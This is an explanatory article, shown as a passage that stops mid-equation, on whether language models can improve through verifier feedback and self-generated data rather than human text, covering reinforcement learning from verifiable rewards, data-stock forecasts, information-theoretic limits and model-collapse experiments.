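# Can language models improve through external feedback instead of human data? The argument and the comparison with human knowledge

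## What would it mean for feedback to replace human data?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Nearly all of its ability comes from human data, meaning the books, web pages, code, worked examples and ratings that people produce. In recent years developers have added training in which a computer checks the model's attempts and the model learns from the results. Many researchers expect this feedback to supplement human writing, some expect it to replace human writing, and a few think a machine could do without it from the start.

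Programming is the clearest example. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and somebody has written a dozen test lists with their correct medians. The model writes sixteen programs. A computer runs each on the test lists, and three give the right answer every time. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make programs like those three more likely. Nobody has to read the programs, and one of the three may use a trick that appears nowhere in the text the model learned from.

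### How the training works

The model in this example could write plausible programs before the first test ran. It learned to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the model's weights to make the token the human writer used more probable. Developers usually then train the model on a smaller set of demonstrations and on ratings, in which people mark the answers they prefer.

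The loop of writing and testing programs comes after that. Its name is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model receives a task $x$ and produces an attempt $y$, and an automatic check returns a reward $r(x,y)$, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training raises the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

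where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. One common method compares each attempt with the others on the same task. Three passes in sixteen make an average reward of about 0.19, so training raises the probability of each passing program with a strength of 0.81 and lowers that of each failing program with a strength of 0.19. If all sixteen fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds now and then.

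The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores the attempts. Here it is a set of tests, but it could also be a proof checker, a laboratory measurement, a person or another model. The sixteen programs are synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated, whether filtered or unfiltered.

How model output is filtered before training matters a good deal. In January 2025 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, claimed that AI training had already used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. He said models would now write essays and grade the essays themselves. A model that grades its own essay gets no external feedback (a signal from outside the model), and Musk asked how anyone would tell a real answer from a hallucinated one. In the same article, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing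 Institute warned of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on unfiltered model output.

### Extension, replacement and starting from scratch

People who say feedback can replace human data may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The extension claim, the most modest, is that feedback can improve a model beyond what its human data taught it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, is an example from formal mathematics. According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), it began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more with feedback from a proof checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

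The replacement claim is that, after such a start, a model needs no further human data. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe this as their vision for the field: "Humans only bootstrap the system", and the model then repeatedly gathers data, judges it and retrains itself. Their definition of self-improvement allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction.

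This leaves the question of who writes the tests. Somebody wrote the dozen lists of numbers in the median example, and a model that has mastered medians needs harder tasks with checks of their own. If people keep writing those, they are supplying verifiers instead of text to imitate, and a developer could truthfully report that a model learns from no new human data while a large staff writes its tasks and checks. Google, Microsoft and other large companies already do something like this, spending heavily on experts who write problem sets for their models, as 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* reported in January 2026. A strong version of the replacement claim has to cover the tasks and the checks as well as the answers.

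The stronger, from-scratch claim is that feedback would be enough for a model whose weights start out random, with no pretraining on human text. In the median example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ possible strings of 100 tokens. A random model would in practice never produce one that passes the tests, so its reward would stay at zero. A defender of the claim has to propose a series of progressively harder tasks, starting with ones easy enough for lucky guesses to earn some reward. The usual precedents are AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and the human species, which had no older civilisation's books to read. AlphaProof does not support the claim because it combines AlphaZero's learning method with a pretrained language model, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

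The meaning of each claim also depends on whether it is about what is possible in principle, what is practical, or what is likely soon. A process may be possible in principle, because some finite number of attempts and checks would be enough, yet need more time and money than anyone has. It may also become practical eventually but be unlikely to do so in the next few years. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an AI learn by trial and error to steer the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, where a wrong move would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Her fellow panellist Kyle Cranmer said that this kind of learning works well where experiments are fast and nearly free, as in board games, but that every experiment on a physical system takes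 time and money. His objection is about whether such learning is practical and doesn't show that it is impossible, though people on both sides of the debate tend to conflate the two.

### How much human text is left

The question matters to forecasters because the answer affects what they should expect to limit AI progress. If models improve mainly by training on more human text, progress should slow when developers run short of it. If models can instead improve by attempting tasks and having the results checked, the limits become computing power and the speed of the checks.

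Much of the discussion goes back to *Will we run out of data?* (2022), in which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In June 2024 they published a revised forecast with a later date. They multiply the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and count one token for every four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrive at about 510 trillion tokens. They then keep only the 10 to 40 percent that is good enough to train on, and multiply that by three to five because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once.

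*Will we run out of data?*, the summary that the authors' institute, Epoch AI, published alongside the revision, puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year and that the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. In the median projection, training sets become as large as the stock in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. That date comes sooner if developers train a small model on more text than is efficient, which makes the finished model cheaper to run. At five times the efficient amount, the stock lasts until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have lasted only until 2025.

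The date moved by four years because of two findings about training. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and papers, which increased the stock of usable text fivefold, and training on the same text repeatedly did little harm. Another finding of similar importance could move the date again.

In April 2026, ForkLog reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. This one disclosed figure is below the forecast trend, since growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion in 2024 would have given about 58 trillion by now. DeepSeek's corpus is between a third and a half of the roughly 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens. It is only about a tenth of the 300 trillion because that figure counts the same text several times.

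Demand for text has probably grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the one before, until OpenAI broke that pattern with GPT-5 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the bottlenecks to scaling through 2030, including data, can probably be overcome.

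Human text still has value. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk") reported in July 2026 that AI companies were ordering used books in lots of a thousand to a million. Researchers are also getting more out of text they already have. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compares two 8-billion-parameter models, each limited to 10 billion tokens of original documents and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One trained on the documents four times, and its progress flattened. The other trained on them once, with added passages of reasoning about their content, and kept improving, most clearly in mathematics. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang (2026) has a model write its own additional pretraining text from a fixed collection of human text, without help from a stronger model.

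These methods stretch human data, and neither depends on an outside check like the one that ran the median programs. Their success therefore supports the view that developers can postpone a data shortage, but it is little evidence about whether feedback can replace human data. According to The Living Library, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concludes that synthetic data has not yet proved a full substitute for real data, particularly in pretraining.

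### Generation, selection, accumulation

Progress without a teacher requires producing variants, keeping the better ones, and building later attempts on what was kept. In the programming example, the model generates programs, the tests select among them, and the updated weights carry the results into later attempts. Similarly, a potter tries a new mixture of clay, the kiln cracks the bad pots, and apprentices start from the mixture that held. The same description fits a laboratory, so machines and human traditions can be compared without assuming that they work alike inside.

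Separating generation, selection and accumulation also helps to locate a failure. If all sixteen programs fail, the problem is in generation. If every test list is in ascending order, an incorrect program that just returns the middle entry will pass, and the problem is in selection. Accumulation is missing when a model solves a problem in one conversation and retains nothing for the next, which Silver and Sutton regard as a main defect of present systems.

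### Where researchers disagree

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, made the best-known case for moving beyond human data. They argue that most of the text that could still improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from it. They think human ratings do not solve this, because experts who judge a plan before it is tried will mark down good ideas they fail to appreciate. They say a machine trained on human thought from a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms, whereas people got past each stage by running experiments.

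Silver and Sutton instead propose an agent that acts in the world over months or years and learns from the consequences. Its rewards would be grounded in measured effects, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or tensile strength for a system that looks for new materials. People may still supply some of these signals. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tastes good is giving grounded feedback, while an expert who approves of the recipe beforehand is not. Users would also correct the reward when it turned out to measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton say that "experience and human data are not exact opposites", and they defend a loose form of the replacement claim, in which a little human input guides a great deal of learning by the agent. They concede that real trials, such as those of a new drug, cannot be hurried and may slow the process.

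The historical argument is good evidence that a learner needs contact with something beyond what it has read. It doesn't settle whether a language model can use that contact as people did, and opinions differ on this.

One camp thinks that selection and enough computation will suffice. Its supporters usually cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that the largest advances in AI came from general methods of learning and search running on ever more computing power, and that human insight built into the programs mattered less. A bolder form of this view, the "reward is enough" hypothesis, holds that pursuing a single reward well enough in a rich environment could produce general intelligence, because even a simple goal demands many skills. But the approach needs ways to check answers, and The Decoder names problems without a clear right or wrong answer as perhaps its biggest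 challenge.

Others think that language models lack something human learners have. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, points out that children become intelligent by dealing with the physical world in real time, not by reading trillions of words. 아시아경제 reports that he therefore wants a different architecture, a "world model" trained on video and sensory data. Silver also uses infants as an example, and he showed his audience in Heidelberg a film of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. Both men think text is not enough, but Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for learning from experience. LeCun doubts that a system built around text is the right learner. If he is right, a language model could pass any number of program tests and still not learn what a baby learns by handling toys.

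## Where can new information come from if no human supplies it?

LeCun's doubt is about one kind of learner, but an older objection applies to all of them. If a fact is missing from the text a model learned from, rearranging that text or generating more text from it cannot supply the fact. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality, which is the strongest argument in principle against improvement without human data. In comments under harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), the essayist Gwern suggested asking of any such training scheme, "where is new information coming from?"

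### The data processing inequality

Suppose a language has 1,000 nouns, each equally likely to be masculine or feminine, and nothing about a noun hints at its gender. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so the full list of genders, $X$, holds 1,000 bits. A collection of texts, $Y$, reveals the gender of 600 of the nouns. A model, $Z$, learns only from these texts.

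The mutual information $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. Here it is 600. The three variables form a Markov chain, $X\to Y\to Z$, when $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. In that case

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y),$$

so the model can know at most 600 bits about the genders, however clever its training.

The proof is short. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write what $Y$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$ in two equivalent ways:

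$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

In a Markov chain $X \to Y \to Z$, $Z$ adds no information about $X$ once $Y$ is known, so $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero. Since $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative, $I(X;Z)$ cannot be larger than $I(X;Y)$.

Li and colleagues apply this to a loop in which a model writes text and its successor trains on that text alone. The successor depends on $X$ only through the current model, so it can't have more information about $X$ than the current model has. Random sampling doesn't change this. Coin tosses for the 400 nouns the noun model has never seen would give about 200 right answers, but the model would have no way to identify which 200.

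The theorem applies only if nothing else about $X$ reaches the model after $Y$. It also counts information as though the learner had unlimited time to extract it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are sceptical that language models will soon improve themselves without limit, but they don't base their argument on this inequality. They point out that a theorem prover and a plain statistical model working from the same data both obey it, so it can't be used to predict which will discover more.

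### Observation

The noun model could ask a speaker. Each answer about an unseen noun brings one bit, and after 400 answers the model has the whole list. This is consistent with the theorem, because information about $X$ now reaches the model by a route that bypasses the original texts. Li and colleagues write $S$ for any such outside signal and obtain a new limit for each round of training:

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

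The last term is the information about $X$ that the signal adds to what the model already contains. An external signal adds nothing if it only repeats what the model has learned.

A measuring instrument can supply new information instead of a person. A thermometer that reads from 0 to 102.3 degrees in steps of a tenth has 1,024 possible readings, so one reading supplies at most $\log_2 1{,}024=10$ bits. Zenil and colleagues stress that external information need not be human text. A failed experiment can correct a model, while a large amount of human writing may only repeat what the model already represents.

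### Selection by a verifier

Suppose a model writes 1,024 programs for the median task and a verifier picks the best one. The verifier contributes only the choice, which is worth at most 10 bits because ten halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to one. The gain reaches 10 bits only if every candidate was equally likely to win. If the model could already narrow the winner to two programs, the choice adds at most one bit. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, a 2025 essay by Gwern, puts the gain at under 10 bits when a person chooses from the same number of samples.

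Ten bits is far less than the roughly 1,660 needed to specify an arbitrary string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Selection still works because pretraining has already made most of those strings very unlikely. If a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, identifying a correct one takes only about 10 more bits, which the tests can supply.

When selecting from a single batch, each additional bit of information doubles the number of samples needed, so 10 bits takes about a thousand samples and 20 bits takes about a million. Ten rounds of choosing between two variants, with each round starting from the last winner, supply up to 10 bits with only 20 samples. But this requires a verifier that can detect partial progress. If every half-finished program fails the tests, the tests give no basis for choosing between variants.

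The bits also carry information only about what the verifier checks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports that, in the long run, retraining on filtered output brings a model's knowledge to that of its verifier, including the verifier's errors. The verifier also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts and report, without giving figures, that it became harsher each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it judged had not changed.

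In the 2022 post, harsimony argued that the quality of the filter sets the upper limit on performance, and defended the idea in the comments with an example from Go. A model that plays against random moves soon wins every game, and an untrained model that plays a superhuman opponent loses every game. In both cases the result never varies, so it carries no information. Gwern replied that the model can also learn from the superhuman opponent's moves, which show it the best move in about 80 positions per game. A model that imitates those moves can improve while losing every time.

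Even a random opponent can provide useful information. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns the rules of a game, could infer the rules of Go by watching random play and then practise alone until it was superhuman. The rules contain little information, and it is not obvious how to measure the information that practice adds.

### Go and French nouns

AlphaZero started with the rules of Go. Those rules, its learning program and some random numbers determined every game it played against itself, so by Shannon's definition of information it learned nothing about Go that it did not already have. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the definition misses something, since the trained system plays better than any human and stores a great deal in its weights (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

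Gwern's explanation is that anyone who can run the game has access to all of its complexity. Strong play follows from the rules by computation. French is different, because it isn't a procedure that produces more French when someone runs it. The gender of a noun is a convention among speakers, and if a model met no hint of it in training, no amount of thought will recover it. (Real French nouns often have endings that give a hint, unlike the 1,000 nouns above.)

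Most practical problems require both computation and outside information. Gwern imagines a Go program that doesn't know the komi, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second. It could train itself for komi of both 6.5 and 7.5, then ask a person which applies. The answer would give the program only one bit of information, but that would be enough to choose between two strategies that took an enormous amount of computation to develop.

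This is a problem for the criterion Li and colleagues propose, that synthetic data can improve a model only if an outside signal adds information. They count proof checkers among the signals that work. But a proof checker is a fixed program whose verdict depends only on its code and the proof it is given. A learner that already has the code gains no Shannon information by running it, though it does gain a valuable answer that it had not worked out. Likewise, the 10 bits in the selection example are 10 bits only for a model that cannot predict the test results itself.

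In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern uses the same point to argue that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye". Suppose a developer generates many games with Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, and trains a language model on the transcripts. A simple search program with enough time could find moves at least as good from the rules alone, so the transcripts contain no new information about chess. The model still improves, because it learns to quickly produce moves that the engine found by long search.

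Zenil and colleagues give a small case where one can calculate the effect of effort. A list of $n$ positions contains a single 1 among zeros, and the task is to say where the 1 is. The complete list settles the question. A learner with time to inspect only $b$ positions gets

$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits on average. With 1,024 positions, inspecting one gives about 0.01 bits, inspecting half gives 5.5, and inspecting all of them gives 10. The list is the same in each case.

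### Information for a learner with limited time

Several researchers have tried to build the learner's limits into the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which by Shannon's measure can contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans even if the reader cannot break the cipher. The paper instead measures how much a message improves the best predictions a restricted family of predictors can make. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) observes that decrypting a text increases the information in it by this measure.

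Finzi and colleagues go further and separate the patterns that a limited learner can find from the part of the data that remains noise to it. They consider all programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and look for the one that minimises a total length in bits:

$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program, and the other term is the expected length of the data when compressed using the program's predictions. The length of the best program, $S_T(X)=|P^\star|$, is the epiplexity of the data. The value of the other term for that program, $H_T(X)$, is the time-bounded entropy. A series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a long program predicts it no better than a short one. A string of alternating zeros and ones has very little of either.

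Their theorem about creating information concerns pseudorandom generators, programs $G$ that stretch a random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits. No fast (polynomial-time) program can tell the output from random bits with more than a tiny advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. For an observer limited to fast programs, the time-bounded entropy of the output exceeds that of the seed by almost all of the $n-k$ added bits, falling short by at most $n\varepsilon(k)$ plus a constant. If a generator turned 256 bits into a million, the output's Shannon entropy would still be at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy would be nearly a million. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

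So a deterministic computation can increase information, in this sense, for a learner with limited time. But the increase in the theorem is all noise. The epiplexity of the generator's pseudorandom output stays close to constant, so the output would be of little use for training. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about useful structure. They show that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length, which they call "very modest", but their proof does not produce an example. They also think it likely, but do not prove, that a short program can generate data whose best time-limited model is longer than the program by any amount.

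The better evidence for structure comes from experiments with elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from a random start. They estimated epiplexity from the training runs, roughly as the area between the error curve and its final level. Rule 15 produced trivial output, and the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Rule 30 produced output that looked like noise, and the models made no progress. Under rule 54 the error kept falling slowly, and the models acquired a lot of structure. The amount of structure the models learned therefore differed widely between the three rules, even though the programs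 were the same length and ran for the same number of steps.

In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models work through the intermediate steps. Above a certain amount of computing power, these models did better and the epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because they had found the short rule itself. The other models had to learn a longer collection of approximate patterns. High epiplexity can therefore be a sign that the learner lacks the power to find a simple explanation. The researchers consider this case unusual and expect that more computing power will normally uncover more structure in natural data.

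Finzi and colleagues also tested whether the structure is useful for other tasks. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. By Shannon's measure, both formats contain the same information. The position-first format is harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it did as well as the others on chess puzzles and better at judging which side had the advantage. This is encouraging, but they warn that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to a given task.

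It is also awkward to measure, because the area under the error curve is a heuristic and the more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimate naturally yields a signal that takes little enough compute to guide training batch by batch.

The blogger Nottingham, writing as a non-specialist, raises a different objection to all attempts to get around the inequality, arguing that information gets in through the choice of how to process the data. For example, someone who breaks a cipher by trying every key needs to know the language to recognise which output is ordinary text. The objection is fair for any processing step that was itself learned from a large amount of data, but it is weaker against AlphaZero, because the rules and the learning program are both short.

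### Knowledge that a model has but rarely shows

A model can also improve without new information or much computation if it already has knowledge that it seldom uses. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a model has perfect knowledge of an answer but is very unlikely to write it even once in repeated sampling. A verifier that only has access to the samples cannot select an answer that is not among them.

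Gwern cites an experiment in which OpenAI had a large GPT-3 model translate sentences into French and then trained a small model on the translations. The small model improved greatly, although simple sentences can teach very little French. Gwern thinks it had already learned the French it needed from ordinary text, and that the examples showed it which task to perform. Similarly, a model can answer a question twenty times and then train on its most common answer. If eleven of the twenty agree, training on their answer adds no outside information, but it can make a usually correct answer more consistent. Gwern expects this to work only once. After the model reliably gives its best answer, further rounds may tidy up its output but cannot keep improving it.

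### Theorems, boiling points, rulings and secrets

A theorem follows from the axioms, much as strong play in Go follows from the rules. In an online explanation that shares its title with *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, kothasuhas notes that a short program could go through all finite strings and keep those that the proof checker Lean accepts. It would eventually reach every theorem that Lean can check. But almost none of the strings would pass, just as almost no random programs would solve the median task, so in practice a learner needs to propose proofs far better than chance would.

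As far as anyone knows, the boiling point of a new solvent follows from the laws of physics and the structure of the molecule, so a model that had both could try to calculate it. But those laws came from observation, and heating a flask may take much less work than an accurate calculation. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about natural data in general. Simulating basic physics might explain the data with a much shorter program, but it would probably take more computation than any physical observer could perform.

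Statutes and earlier cases may make one court ruling likely, and a model can work out how likely. But the ruling becomes a fact only when the judges make it. If they could reasonably have ruled either way, the model has to find out what they decided, just as it has to find out the gender of a French noun.

Even experiments may be unable to reveal a private fact, such as the name of somebody's childhood cat. If the owner will answer questions and 1,024 names are equally likely, ten questions that each halve the list will identify the right one. Guessing names one at a time is much slower, since the first guess yields on average only about a hundredth of a bit of information. If the owner has forgotten the name and no record or other trace survives, no feedback can recover it.

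## Why does training on a model's own output sometimes degrade it and sometimes improve it?

The data processing inequality limits only what a model can gain from its own output. Repeated retraining can still cause losses, even when every round of training goes as well as possible.

### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. The researcher then throws the measurements away, draws 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

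Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the curve that produced the current sample of $n$ heights, and let $\bar x$ be the sample's average. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from $\bar x$:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\mu)^2-(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

On the right, the sum term averages $\sigma^2$, and the subtracted term averages $\sigma^2/n$ because that is the variance of the mean of $n$ independent draws. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore $(1-1/n)\,\sigma^2$, slightly below $\sigma^2$. After $t$ rounds, it is $(1-1/n)^t$ of the original. With 100 heights per round, $0.99^{100}$ or about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds, while the same loss takes 10,000 rounds with 10,000 heights per round.

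The fitted mean drifts as well. If heights originally had a standard deviation of 10 cm and many researchers each ran the procedure for 100 rounds, their final means would have a standard deviation of about 8 cm. Each researcher would end up with a curve that is too narrow and probably centered in the wrong place.

The average of 37 percent is also too optimistic for most runs, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull it up. The median run keeps about 13 percent of its variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ holds the expected variance constant, but the median run still keeps only about 36 percent. This is because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall of 10 percent followed by a rise of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns that an error averaged over runs can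 miss a collapse that is very likely in any single run. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that with three or more samples per round, the variance goes to zero with probability one.

The same happens with words. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in a text, a sample of a thousand words has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the sample misses the word, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce it again. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, and show that each round of resampling $N$ words reduces this chance by a fraction $1/N$ on average. Eventually only one word remains. A neural network loses words less easily, because it usually gives some probability to words missing from its latest training sample, but it still loses rare material first.

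### What happens with unlimited samples

A language model can write billions of tokens, so small samples may not be its main problem. Let $Q$ be the current model's distribution over texts and $R$ its successor's. Training the successor on the current model's output minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[-\log R(X)]=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ doesn't depend on the successor $R$, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only when $R$ equals $Q$, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the original model. As Zenil and colleagues put it, pure self-imitation has no direction of improvement. Perfect training on unlimited unfiltered output would only reproduce the original model.

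This holds if the model writes each token with exactly the probability it assigns to it, which is called sampling at temperature 1. A lower temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives "doctor" a 60 percent chance and "physician" 40 percent, then at temperature 0.5 it writes "doctor" 69 percent of the time. A successor trained on that output learns to give "doctor" a 69 percent chance. If each successor also samples at temperature 0.5, the next three generations write "doctor" 84, 96 and 99.8 percent of the time. Temperatures above 1 push the two words towards equal odds.

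This kind of sharpening is easier to undo than the loss of a rare word. Sampling the first successor at temperature 2 would restore the 60 to 40 odds, but no temperature can bring back a word whose probability has reached zero. Real training loops use limited samples and often low temperatures, so they tend to cause both problems.

### Replacing the original data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. They attribute collapse mainly to the finite size of the training samples. Further errors arise when a model cannot represent the data exactly or the training method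 doesn't find the best fit.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then predicted the 64 tokens following each 64-token block, and those predictions became the training set for the next generation. With no original text in the later training sets, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. (A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely ones.) This is clearly worse, though still far better than the 115 the model scored before fine-tuning. Individual passages could go badly wrong. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

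When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 percent of the original articles into each generation's training, they saw only minor degradation. But they also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original articles. In both versions, they generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so sharpens the output much as a low temperature does. The experiment therefore shows that this particular loop degrades a model, but not how much of the degradation comes from limited samples and how much from sharpening.

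Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody building a real model throws the old data away. They trained small language models, with 9 to 126 million parameters, on a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size, which the researchers either used in place of the old stories or added to them. They then trained a new model from random weights on the resulting data.

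The smallest model's loss on held-out stories (the logarithm of perplexity) started at 1.82. With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 in the fourth generation and 2.91 in the tenth, which means perplexity rose from about 6 to about 18. With accumulation, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the loss with replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, which is close to useless, while the loss with accumulation was 1.75 in the fourth.

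Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version in which each generation trained on an equally large set written entirely by the previous model. The loss still rose, to 2.18 in the fourth generation, so the benefit of keeping the original data doesn't come only from having more text. The slight improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 is weaker evidence, since the later models trained for more steps and that alone might explain it.

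GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. Although no person had written them, this fixed set of stories prevented the collapse because it stayed outside the loop. People were still an indirect source, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically, for linear regression. If each round of generated data replaces the last, every round adds an equal amount of new error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times as large as after one. With accumulation, the data from round $i$ make up only a fraction $1/i$ of the training set when they arrive, and their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total is

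$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64,$$

so the error never exceeds 1.64 times its initial value, however many rounds follow. If each model instead writes the entire larger set afresh, the sum is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$, which reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing slowly.

This limits how much the model can degrade but gives it no way to improve. In a further experiment with images of faces, the error kept rising slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses became rarer. The original data also shrink as a share of the total, to 1 percent after 100 rounds, which raises the question of how much outside data a loop needs.

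Zenil and colleagues answer this question for a simple case in which each new model is a mixture of the true distribution, with weight $\alpha_t$, and the previous model. The remaining error is the initial error multiplied by $(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots$. If the weights are $\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac14,\ldots$, the error falls to 1 percent of its initial value after 99 rounds and eventually disappears, even though the share of outside data goes to zero. If the weights are $\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\tfrac1{16},\ldots$, the error never falls below half its initial value. The error disappears when the sum of the weights grows without limit, as it does in the first case but not the second. The proportion of human text in a training set is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is becoming less accurate.

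### How a verifier changes the result

Neither experiment filtered the generated text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* also analyses linear regression, but with an external verifier that rejects some of the generated data.

Suppose the true price of flats in a city is 5,000 euros per square metre, and a model that has seen only a few sales estimates 5,300. The model generates artificial sales scattered around 5,300. A verifier, whose own estimate is 5,100, rejects any sale too far from that figure. It rejects more of the high prices than the low ones, so the accepted sales average less than 5,300, perhaps 5,220. Retraining the model on these sales improves its estimate, and further rounds move it closer to 5,100.

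The paper writes each round as

$$\hat\theta_{k+1}=T(\hat\theta_k)+\eta_{k+1},$$

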